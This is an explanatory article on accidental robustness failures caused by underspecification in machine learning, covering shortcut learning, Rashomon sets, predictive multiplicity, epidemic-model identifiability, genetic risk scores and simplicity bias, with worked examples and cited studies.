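# Accidental robustness failures from underspecification in machine learning

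## Training, testing and failure without an attacker

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The fitted program, called a model, can fail even when people use it exactly as its makers intended. For example, a photo-sorting program may miss a cow because it is standing on a beach, although nobody has tampered with the picture. That mistake hardly matters in a family album, but the same kind of mistake in a cancer detector or a car can injure someone. A harmful error that nobody tried to cause is called an accidental failure, as distinct from an attack, which is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail, for example by altering its input.

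Many accidental failures have a common source in how developers build and test models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named it underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a validated model, including the model class, data, objective, optimiser, settings and test. It is underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere. This raises the questions of how a model can pass its tests and still be fragile, and how the harm from such accidents compares with the harm from attacks.

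### Fitting a model and testing it

Suppose a developer wants a program that finds cows in photographs. She collects several thousand pictures and labels each one "cow" or "no cow". Her model is a large formula that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a picture's pixels into a score for "cow". The weights start at arbitrary values, so the first scores are worthless. A loss function converts each wrong answer into a penalty, and an optimiser changes the weights a little in whichever direction lowers the penalty. After many rounds, the scores match the labels.

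What the developer cares about is the penalty on pictures still to come. In the usual notation this is the expected loss

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P,

where f is the model, X a picture, Y its correct label, ℓ the loss function and P the distribution that supplies the pictures. She cannot compute this quantity, because she does not have all the pictures in P. Training lowers the average loss on the pictures she does have.

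A low loss on those pictures proves little, since a model with enough weights can memorise them. Developers therefore keep a random part of the collection out of training and use it only to check the model, in what is called the held-out test. Because the split is random, the held-out pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures, and a model that had only memorised its examples would do badly on them.

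A good held-out score is evidence of a model's aggregate performance on future data from P, and D'Amour and colleagues describe it as a contract about that performance. Suppose a held-out test has 10,000 pictures, half of them with cows, and 50 of the cows stand somewhere other than on grass. A model that misses all 50 loses only half a percentage point. If the test has no such cows, its score does not fall at all. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Arnold and Toner (2021) likewise point out that the spot checks common in industry, which sample a model's decisions, may show acceptable behaviour on average but give no confidence about extreme cases.

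### Cows on grass, cows on beaches

The developer's pictures came from farms, so problems begin when users upload holiday photographs from the coast. A difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. The shift can be small, and a person looking at the new pictures may not notice any difference that matters.

Whether the shift does harm depends on which rule the model has learned. If nearly all the cows in the collection stand on grass, detecting grass predicts the label "cow" very well. It is a shortcut, a rule that predicts well on the training distribution but fails when an incidental correlation breaks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) orders decision rules by how widely they generalise. Some fail even on the training pictures. Memorised answers fit the training pictures but fail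 on held-out ones. A grass detector works on both but fails on pictures of cows on a beach. A rule based on the animal itself works on all of these, and is the rule the developer intended. A held-out test cannot distinguish the grass detector from the cow detector, because grass and cows also appear together in the held-out pictures. A separate set of pictures of cows on beaches could distinguish them. Such a set is a stress test, an evaluation built to check a required behaviour that the held-out test does not check.

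If several rules fit the data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one the pipeline returns. This influence is called inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues showed its effect with toy images of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons at the top left or bottom right, and moons were smaller. Shape, position or a count of white pixels would each have separated the two classes. A simple fully connected network used position, and its accuracy dropped to chance once the shapes moved. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have used position.

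Chance plays a part too. The random seed is the number that fixes the arbitrary choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. D'Amour and colleagues found that pipelines identical in everything but the seed can yield models with different shortcuts. Two runs of the cow pipeline might therefore earn the same score, one with a model that leans heavily on grass and the other with a model that leans mostly on the outline of the animal. The developer has no reason to prefer either. (The usual symbol for the set of all such near-equal models is F*.)

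A model is robust for a given use if it keeps working under the changes that use will bring. A cow finder for holiday albums needs to work on photos of beaches but not on X-rays, and only somebody who knows it will be used on holiday albums can specify that.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three cow photographs through a commercial image-labelling service. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of two pictures taken by the sea. Three pictures can only illustrate the problem, but they also measured it using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained a standard image network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at those locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region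 with the same species. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The mix of species probably does not explain the gap, because it was similar in both groups.

Background probably does not explain the whole gap. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, removing most of the scenery, errors halved to 8.14% in familiar places and 19.56% in new ones, so the model still erred more than twice as often in new places. Lighting and camera angle also differ between locations, and cropping does not remove those differences. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) similarly argues that when image models are tested on unusual backgrounds, low accuracy may reflect confusion between similar classes as much as reliance on the scene. A drop in score under shift shows that a model is fragile, but identifying the feature responsible requires varying that feature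 alone.

Models newer than the networks of 2018 still have this problem. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 kinds of misleading correlation from questions about real photographs, such as an open umbrella that suggests rain under a plainly sunny sky. None of the 15 vision-language models they tested (models that take both images and text) beat the 40.7% expected from guessing on the original photographs, though they answered between 64% and 85% of ordinary questions correctly. The scores on the original photographs are low partly because the researchers started from questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong and kept those on which a misleading feature made a large difference to at least one strong model. The benchmark shows that many kinds of shortcut exist, but it is a poor guide to how often they cause errors. Human reviewers confirmed a shortcut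 in 194 of GPT-4o's 11,225 mistakes, and they saw only the candidates that GPT-4o itself had proposed. Newer models have since replaced all 15, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats links between objects and backgrounds as an important cause of models reporting things that are not in the picture.

### What "specification" means

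Discussions of these failures use the word "specification" for several different things, and a remedy for one does not always touch the others.

The designer of the cow finder wants it to find every cow, wherever the cow stands. In 2018 researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind called this kind of goal the ideal specification, or the "wishes", in a scheme that Analytics India Magazine summarised. They distinguished it from the design specification, the blueprint developers use to build the system, and from the revealed specification, which is how the system behaves.

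In machine learning, the specification consists largely of the data and the objective. A developer training an image classifier supplies labelled pictures and a penalty for wrong labels. Any requirement these do not express, such as ignoring the background, goes unenforced. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, define underspecification as this gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

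The newest sense of underspecification applies to a model that is already trained. A user's instruction, or prompt, is also an incomplete specification. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Its example is a travel assistant whose developer never told it to mention visas. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), linguists treat such omissions as a common feature of human language.

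These gaps lead to different failures. Sometimes the objective measures the wrong thing. Arnold and Toner cite social media platforms that set out to maximise engagement and ended up recommending conspiracy theories and hate speech, because many users find them engaging. More data will not fix this, since the system already does well by its own measure. The cow finder's objective is fine, because the developer wants correct labels, but the data and the test don't settle which rule should produce them. The pipeline may then return a grass detector, which fails after a distribution shift. When a prompt is incomplete, the model fills in the missing requirement from its defaults. These often work well, but they can change without notice. Yang and colleagues found that moving from one 2024 version of GPT-4o to the next made the model 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt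 did not ask for it.

A structural conflict resembles underspecification but is a different problem, in which a model can reach the best held-out score only by using a feature that will fail in deployment. For example, if many of the cow pictures were so dark that only the meadow was visible, a model that used the meadow would score higher than any model that did not. If the pipeline is merely underspecified, training the cow finder again with another seed could by luck produce a sound model, whereas under a structural conflict a sound model would have to score worse on the test.

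Arnold and Toner divide AI accidents differently, in a framework they credit to the DeepMind group. In a failure of robustness, abnormal or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. These labels can be confusing, because an underspecified pipeline usually causes what this scheme calls a robustness failure rather than a specification failure. One of the brief's invented scenarios is a skin-cancer app that its makers trained and field-tested mainly on data from northern Europe. The app is much less accurate on dark skin, and years pass before public health researchers notice the extra late-stage cancers among Black patients. Arnold and Toner classify the case as a robustness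 failure, though dark skin is not an abnormal input. The data and field tests were at fault, and the long delay was a failure to monitor. Assurance matters most where errors can do serious harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, and that engineers also need to thoroughly understand a system's inner workings.

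### Accidents and attacks

The modern use of "accident" in this field comes largely from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have specified the wrong objective, or may have a correct way to judge results that takes too much time or money to use often. Or the objective may be right and the harm may come from poor or insufficient training data, or from a model that is not expressive enough. Distribution shift belongs in this last group, as does the grass detector. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose office habits become dangerous on a factory floor. Amodei and colleagues worried especially about silent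 bad decisions, since a model may give no sign that its inputs have become unfamiliar.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from a group at Microsoft and Harvard, separates eleven intentional failures, in which an active adversary tries to subvert the system, from six unintentional ones. The unintentional failures include distribution shift, ordinary image corruption such as noise or tilting, and testing under unrealistic conditions. This list is more useful than the paper's general definition of an unintentional failure, a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That definition fits a badly chosen objective better than it fits a classifier that fails to recognize a cow, because the classifier's output is not correct in any sense.

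Both documents are now useful mainly as history of the terms. They describe the systems of their day, and Microsoft has since added a separate list for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, announced in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The distinction in the two earlier documents remains usable because it depends on what people were trying to do, not on what happened inside the model. Arnold and Toner imagine driverless taxis that brake hard whenever a bus passes with a singer's face on its side. The advertiser wanted to sell concert tickets, so the resulting collisions are accidents. If someone had printed the face to stop the taxis, the same collisions would be the result of an attack.

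Researchers have paid more attention to attacks than to accidental failures. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted more than 200 papers on attacks in the two years before they wrote. Yet in their entry on unrealistic testing, they draw on earlier work by Justin Gilmer and colleagues to suggest that a stop sign is more likely to go missing because the wind has knocked it down than because an attacker has altered it to fool a car. This is a judgement about plausibility. Counts of real incidents might test it, but they have difficulties of their own.

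## How training data can fit many different models

The cow finder's developer cannot learn from a held-out score whether the model detects cows or grass. D'Amour and colleagues defined this problem for any model fitted to data, from a deep network to a formula with two adjustable numbers. Small models are the best place to start because we can calculate exactly what the test misses.

### The near-optimal set

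Let F be the model class, meaning every function that a given kind of model can compute as its weights vary. A pipeline searches F for a model with a low expected loss R_P(f), which D'Amour and colleagues call the predictive risk. The held-out test estimates it by averaging the loss over m examples:

R̂(f) = (1/m) [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(x_m), y_m)].

The near-optimal set F* contains the models that the pipeline could return and whose predictive risk is about as low as the pipeline can reach. If ε is the largest gap that still counts as "about as low", then

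F* = { f in F : the pipeline could return f, and R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε },

where R_min is the lowest risk among the models the pipeline could return. The developer has to choose ε. With 10,000 held-out pictures and an accuracy of 95%, the luck of the draw alone typically moves the score by about 0.2 percentage points, so she has little reason to care about gaps smaller than that.

A large F* does no harm by itself. Two networks can contain the same units in a different order, so that their weights differ but their outputs never do. The trouble begins when members of F* behave differently on the distribution Q that supplies the inputs in actual use. The spread

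max R_Q(f) − min R_Q(f), taken over all f in F*,

measures how much the held-out test has left open. If the spread is close to zero, any member will serve. If it is large, the same good score is compatible with a good result in use and with a bad one, and some arbitrary detail of the training run may decide which of them the user gets.

Underspecification is therefore a property of the pipeline, and nobody can find it by looking at one trained model. Because D'Amour and colleagues count validation as part of the pipeline, a developer who adds a stress test and rejects every model that fails it has changed the pipeline and made F* smaller. Collecting more pictures from the same farms may not make F* smaller. F* depends on the risk, which an infinitely large held-out test would measure, so more test data won't separate models with equal risk.

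### An example with two weights

Suppose a model predicts a number y from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, using the formula

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The correct answer is always y = x₁. In the training data, however, the two inputs are always equal, as if every cow stood on grass and every empty picture showed bare ground. Because x₂ = x₁, the prediction becomes (w₁ + w₂)x₁, and the average squared error is

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² E[x₁²].

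This is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the near-optimal set is a straight line of solutions. The weights (1, 0) fit perfectly, and so do (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4). Held-out examples from the same source also have x₁ = x₂, so all these models get a perfect test score too.

Gradient descent, the standard optimiser, changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error. Here the slope is the same for both weights,

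−2(1 − w₁ − w₂) E[x₁²],

so each step adds the same amount to w₁ as to w₂. Their sum moves towards 1 and their difference never changes. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.3) has a sum of 0 and a difference of 0.6. It must add 0.5 to each weight, and it ends at (0.8, 0.2). A run that starts at (−0.3, 0.3) ends at (0.2, 0.8). Both reach zero error, and only the starting point separates them.

Now let the inputs come apart. In use, x₁ and x₂ vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1, while y = x₁ still holds. For any weights that sum to 1, the error on a single example is

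y − ŷ = (1 − w₁)x₁ − w₂x₂ = w₂(x₁ − x₂).

The variance of x₁ − x₂ is 2, so the average squared error is 2w₂². The first model's error is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 and the second's is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28, which is sixteen times as large. The second model is now worse than a model that always answers 0, which would have an error of 1. The error has no upper limit along the whole line. For example, the weights (5, −4) give an error of 32.

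A million more training examples with x₁ = x₂ would not narrow the set of models that fit, but a single example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and y = 1 would, because only w₁ = 1 fits it. The sound solution (1, 0) was already in the near-optimal set, so the developer would give up no accuracy by choosing it. This is why the problem is underspecification and not a structural conflict. But as D'Amour and Heller point out, a pipeline that could return a model meeting every requirement is not guaranteed to do so.

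### Rashomon sets and conflicting predictions

Long before deep learning, statisticians had noticed that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell different stories about them. His simplest example is a linear model that uses any five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting models come within 1% of the lowest error while giving weight to different variables. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, writes that he realised only after the 2020 project was complete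 that Breiman had already run a small version of its central experiment, which retrained much larger networks from different random seeds.

Researchers now use the term Rashomon set for all the models in a class whose error is within ε of that of the best model, or of a satisfactory reference model. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses a reference model and treats ε as application-specific. The Rashomon set is usually larger than F*, because it includes models that no training run would reach. Computing the set exactly is generally infeasible for a neural network, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) explains. That study instead trains one architecture many times and keeps the near-optimal models, so its "empirical Rashomon set" is close to F*.

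Breiman was concerned with explanation. If equally good formulas rely on different variables, a scientist should not trust an explanation based on any one of them. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) focused instead on the people who receive the predictions. They say a problem has predictive multiplicity when models that perform almost equally well give conflicting predictions, and they measure this by ambiguity and discrepancy. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the current model with a single competitor.

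They computed both for simple linear models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In the best-known dataset, from ProPublica's investigation of the COMPAS risk tool, a model only one percentage point less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for 17% of defendants. Ambiguity at the same one-point tolerance was 44%, and it ranged from 4% to 53% across eight datasets.

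These figures cover every linear model within the tolerance, found by exhaustive search. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 models by an ordinary method, varying only two settings, the ambiguity fell to 10% and the discrepancy to 7%. They warn that casual checks therefore underestimate the problem, which is right if the goal is to show that no conflict exists. But for a developer who would only ever use the ordinary method, the lower figures come closer to describing F*.

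Predictive multiplicity also differs from underspecification in where the models disagree. Marx and colleagues count conflicts on the data that they used to fit the models, and they prove that the discrepancy there can never exceed

2R̂(h₀) + ε,

where h₀ is the model in use and R̂(h₀) is its error rate on that data. The COMPAS model was wrong 32.7% of the time, so at a tolerance of one point the limit is 66.4%, which leaves plenty of room for conflict. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) likewise observes that where outcomes are very noisy, the set of near-optimal models can be large even for a small ε. A classifier with an error rate of 1% and a tolerance of half a point could disagree with a competitor on at most 2.5% of cases.

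That limit gives no protection once the distribution changes. The models (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) agree on every training example, so there is no predictive multiplicity between them, but one of them becomes useless when x₁ and x₂ no longer match. Accurate models that almost always agree on the test data can therefore disagree badly elsewhere.

Breiman suggested averaging the competing models, which many developers now do. In the two-weight example, the average of the two trained models is (0.5, 0.5). Its error after the shift is 0.5, much lower than one model's 1.28 but much higher than the other's 0.08. D'Amour reports the same pattern in the 2020 experiments, where averages often did better on stress tests but could do worse than the best individual model when the models varied a great deal. He compares the practice to averaging contradictory causal explanations that fit the same data,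 which rarely produces the right one.

### An epidemic in its first weeks

The two-weight example depends on inputs that are exactly equal, and real data are seldom so tidy. The first of D'Amour and colleagues' own cases has no duplicated inputs. It uses the SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into S who are still susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

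dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D.

The transmission rate β sets how quickly infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The team generated an epidemic from these same equations, so the model was correct by construction. The task was to recover β and D from the number of infections in the early days and then forecast the rest of the epidemic.

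At the beginning nearly everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I.

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early counts determine little besides that rate. A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 4 has a growth rate of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a day. A disease with β = 0.35 and D = 10 spreads more slowly but lasts longer, and its growth rate is also 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 a day. In both cases infections double about every 2.8 days. Testing the two models on randomly held-out early days would not distinguish them, since they fit those days equally well too.

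What happens later depends on the product βD, the number of people whom one infected person infects at the outset. Epidemiologists write it R₀ (it has nothing to do with the predictive risk). It is 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the first disease and 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 for the second. To find the peak, write s = S/N and i = I/N, and divide the second equation by the first:

di/ds = −1 + 1/(R₀s).

Starting from s ≈ 1 and i ≈ 0, this integrates to

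i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R₀.

Infections stop rising when dI/dt = 0, which happens at s = 1/R₀. Putting that value into the formula gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

i_max = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀.

For R₀ = 2 this is 1 − 1.693/2 = 0.153, or about 15%. For R₀ = 3.5 it is 1 − 2.253/3.5 = 0.356, or about 36%. In a city of 100,000 people, the two forecasts differ by about 20,000 patients at the peak.

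D'Amour and colleagues fitted the parameters by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Similarly, in the two-weight example, the starting difference between the weights remained after training.

Epidemiologists call this a problem of identifiability. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) illustrates it with SIR models whose R₀ is 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5, all of which fit the same early growth and then diverge. *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* (2020) shows more generally that early behaviour determines the difference between the transmission and recovery rates, while the long-run course depends on their ratio.

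The two diseases produce slightly different early data. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (2021) notes that noise-free observations would be enough to determine both parameters, because S is never exactly equal to N. The growth rate at any moment is βs − 1/D. Once 1% of the population has caught the disease, the rate is 0.245 a day for the first disease and 0.2465 for the second, a difference that the noise in real case counts would hide. When 20% have caught it, the rates are 0.15 and 0.18, and the two diseases are much easier to tell apart, but by then the forecast is much less useful. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) likewise finds, in a fuller statistical analysis, that the growth rate becomes known quickly and the separate parameters more slowly.

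More data of the same kind will eventually resolve this case, unlike the case of x₁ = x₂. Information from another source can resolve it sooner. For example, if doctors have measured how long patients stay infectious, D is known and the growth rate gives β, as *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) points out.

### A small shift that harms one model

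In both examples so far the models tie because the data lack some specific piece of information. Models with more adjustable numbers than training examples can tie for a more general reason: many settings of the weights will fit the examples exactly. Modern neural networks are often in this position. Because they are hard to analyse, D'Amour and colleagues proved their result for a simpler relative, the random-feature model:

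f(x) = τ₁σ(w₁·x) + … + τ_Nσ(w_N·x).

Each term applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to a weighted sum of the inputs. The program draws the inner weights w₁, …, w_N at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the outer weights τ. Two runs on the same data differ only in the random draw, which corresponds to the seed.

The analysis covers very large models, in which the numbers of inputs, features and training examples all grow in proportion. In that limit the draw makes almost no difference to the predictive risk, so all the models look equally good on a held-out test. D'Amour and colleagues then picked one model and shifted the average of the inputs slightly, in a direction chosen to hurt that model. Its risk roughly tripled, but the same shift had little effect on models built from other draws.

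A purely linear sketch makes it easier to see how so small a shift can do so much. Let e be the vector of differences between a model's weights and the correct ones, and let the d inputs be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's squared error is then |e|² on average. Adding a fixed vector δ to every input raises it to

|e|² + (e·δ)².

If δ points along e and has length √2, the second term is 2|e|² and the error triples. This shift is small compared with a typical input vector, which has length √d, or 100 when there are 10,000 inputs. The same shift does not affect a second model whose error vector is perpendicular to e, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

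In the same sketch, a shift of that length in a random direction would add only about 2|e|²/d to the error, which is negligible. The theorem proves that equal test risk places no useful limit on how differently models respond to a small shift, but it leaves open how often real-world shifts fall along a weak direction. Those shifts need not be random. For example, moving from farms to beaches breaks the correlation that a grass detector relies on.

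### A thousand genetic risk scores

D'Amour and colleagues used medical genetics to study a natural shift. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up small contributions from many genetic variants, the places in the genome where people differ. It is a linear model, like the one with two weights, and has nearly the same ambiguity. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant that affects the trait and a neighbour that doesn't can predict it about equally well. Researchers commonly group such variants into clusters and use one variant from each.

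The team predicted the pressure inside the eye using data from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. They built 1,000 predictors that drew different representatives from the same 129 clusters. All performed about equally well on held-out people from the British population that had supplied the training data, but their performance varied much more on a second test set, which the study labels "non-British". A predictor that used the standard rule for choosing representatives scored slightly better than the random choices on the British test but had no advantage on the other.

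The pattern makes biological sense because how often two genetic variants are inherited together differs between populations. A nearby variant with no effect of its own may be a good proxy for the causal variant in one population but a poor one in another, just as x₂ could replace x₁ only while the two were equal.

D'Amour and colleagues checked whether the British test was any guide to the other by comparing how the two tests ranked the predictors. The rank correlation was 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.20), on a scale where 1 means the two orders are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. A predictor's rank on the British test therefore accounted for about 2% (0.135 squared) of the variation in its rank on the other.

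Some of that weakness is to be expected. The 1,000 predictors were nearly tied on the British test, so their order there must partly reflect chance, which makes it a poor guide to their order in other populations. The low figure means that the British test is almost no help in choosing among predictors that have already passed it, though it can still help rule out bad ones, since a predictor that failed badly in Britain would probably fail elsewhere too. To choose among the predictors that passed, a clinic with mostly non-British patients would have to measure eye pressure in some of those patients.

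## Why training often picks a fragile solution

Every training run ends with one of the models in F*, and that model can be fragile because the held-out score does not distinguish between them. Sometimes an arbitrary detail of the run determines which model results, and retraining may then give one that behaves differently. In other cases, the training procedure favours one kind of solution so strongly that retraining gives much the same model every time.

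### Arbitrary choices

In the two-weight example, the starting weights alone determined whether training produced a good model or a bad one. The order of the data can have the same effect, because the optimiser usually changes the weights after each small batch of examples.

Suppose the cow finder gives each picture the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures evidence of an animal and x₂ evidence of grass. A positive score means "cow". Training uses the hinge loss, which penalises a cow picture only while its score is below 1. The weights start at zero, and each time a cow picture is penalised, the optimiser adds half the picture's inputs to them. Picture A shows a large cow and a little grass, with inputs (2, 1). Picture B shows a small cow in a wide meadow, with inputs (1, 2).

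If A comes first, the weights become (1, 0.5). B then scores 1 + 1 = 2, so it incurs no penalty and training ends. If B comes first, the weights become (0.5, 1), A scores 2, and training ends there too. Both models fit both pictures. A cow on a beach has inputs (1, −1), where the negative number means the scene is clearly not grass. The first model scores this picture 0.5 and classifies it as a cow, while the second scores it −0.5 and does not.

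In real pipelines, a new seed usually changes both the initial weights and the data order, so it is unclear which one caused a difference between two seeds. The learning rate, an optimiser setting that controls the size of each change to the weights, also matters. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a large learning rate leads networks towards simple patterns that many examples share, while a small one makes complex patterns and memorisation easier. Developers choose such settings mainly to make training run smoothly, but D'Amour and colleagues warn that these choices of convenience can determine how a model behaves in use even when they do not change the held-out score.

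### Features that are easy to learn

By 2020 researchers had described failures of this kind under many names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Geirhos and colleagues grouped these failures as shortcut learning. In their account, the data must contain a shortcut and training must settle on it. The loss penalises only wrong labels, so training can settle on any feature that separates the classes, even one that has little to do with what people mean by the class. Standard image networks of the time labelled a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, because texture was usually enough to identify the objects in their training pictures.

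When a shortcut and the intended rule would both work, training often settles on the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues explained this with the "Principle of Least Effort", a term from linguistics for habits such as shortening "airplane" to "plane". The principle doesn't explain why the shortcut is easier, which depends on the architecture, the data, the loss and the optimiser. They also compared the preference for shortcuts to an effect in animal learning, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn a second, equally reliable signal.

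Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions. It often helps, because a simple rule is less likely to be a memorised list of answers, but it also favours simple shortcuts. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that makes the best use of that feature alone.

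One of their datasets shows how this can happen. The two classes are y = 1 and y = −1. The first input, x₁, always equals y, so one threshold separates the classes. The second, x₂, is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other, so separating them takes two thresholds. All the remaining inputs are noise. Early in training, the average change to an input's weight is roughly proportional to the average of that input times y. This average is 1 for x₁, but for x₂ it is 0 if −1 and 1 are equally common, because the two cancel out. The weights on x₁ therefore grow steadily while those on x₂ hardly move. Soon x₁ alone brings the hinge loss to zero, and the weights on x₂ stop changing.

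Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. With d inputs, the weights on x₁ end up roughly √d times as large as those on x₂. This holds even if x₁ separates the classes by a much narrower gap than x₂ does.

They then tested the idea on pictures that each joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In one class the digit was always 0 and the photograph showed a car; in the other the digit was always 1 and the photograph showed a truck. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 of these pictures and reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the digits at random and left the vehicles alone, the networks did no better than guessing. Replacing the vehicles at random had no effect. Yet one of the four networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when it trained on the vehicles alone.

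Shah and colleagues trained networks on a numerical dataset in which one simple input and 49 complex ones could each predict the class perfectly. Networks trained without the simple input reached 100% accuracy, but those trained with it used only that input, even when there were 249 complex ones. The researchers then added noise that limited the simple input to at most 95% accuracy, while each complex input still allowed 100%. Six networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on the test, even after a search over four training settings. Simplicity bias kept these networks from a more accurate solution that they could represent, rather than only deciding between equally accurate ones. Averaging several independently trained networks did not help much, because they all ignored the complex inputs.

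### Confirmations and corrections

A newer architecture behaves the same way on these pictures. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the digit-and-vehicle test with a small vision transformer, a type of network that came into wide use after Shah's experiments. It scored 99.85% on ordinary test pictures, 48.05% with random digits and 99.85% with random vehicles. They had also developed a training penalty on complicated functions, which improved accuracy on several ordinary tasks. The penalty barely changed accuracy with random digits (47.95%), as one would expect when the shortcut is itself the simple function.

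Artificially joined pictures are an odd basis for conclusions about real data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that researchers used them because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. An ordinary photograph has no separate "simple half" that researchers can swap out. Some evidence does come from less artificial images, though. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks classifying textures often relied on a few coarse patterns instead of many fine ones, although the fine ones predicted the label better.

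Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. In the derivation above, it comes from gradient descent, but Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, argue that it depends on the architecture. They kept the training method and changed only the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function inside each unit. Each of their images joined a digit to a photograph from one of ten classes. With the usual activation function, ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, the network's accuracy was no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. With an activation function tuned for the purpose, the network relied much more on the photographs.

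This shows that gradient descent does not inevitably produce simplicity bias, but the method is far from a solution. Teney and colleagues tuned the function on pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, so they had to know in advance which half of each picture the network should use. With enough further training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digits.

Another explanation is that many more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. A search over the weights is therefore more likely to find a simple function. The two explanations are compatible, and Teney and colleagues say that both architecture and the course of training matter.

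Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, correct the 2020 picture in a different way: which feature a network uses can depend on how much data it has. They treat learning as compression. Describing N labels with the help of a rule p costs

L(p) + N·D(p)

bits, apart from a constant, where L(p) is the length of the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. A longer, sounder rule becomes cheaper than the shortcut once

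N > (L_sound − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_sound).

If the sound rule is 1,000 bits longer but saves 0.1 bits per label, the switch to it comes at 10,000 examples. If both rules predict equally well on the training distribution, the sound rule saves nothing, and more data from that distribution will not cause a switch.

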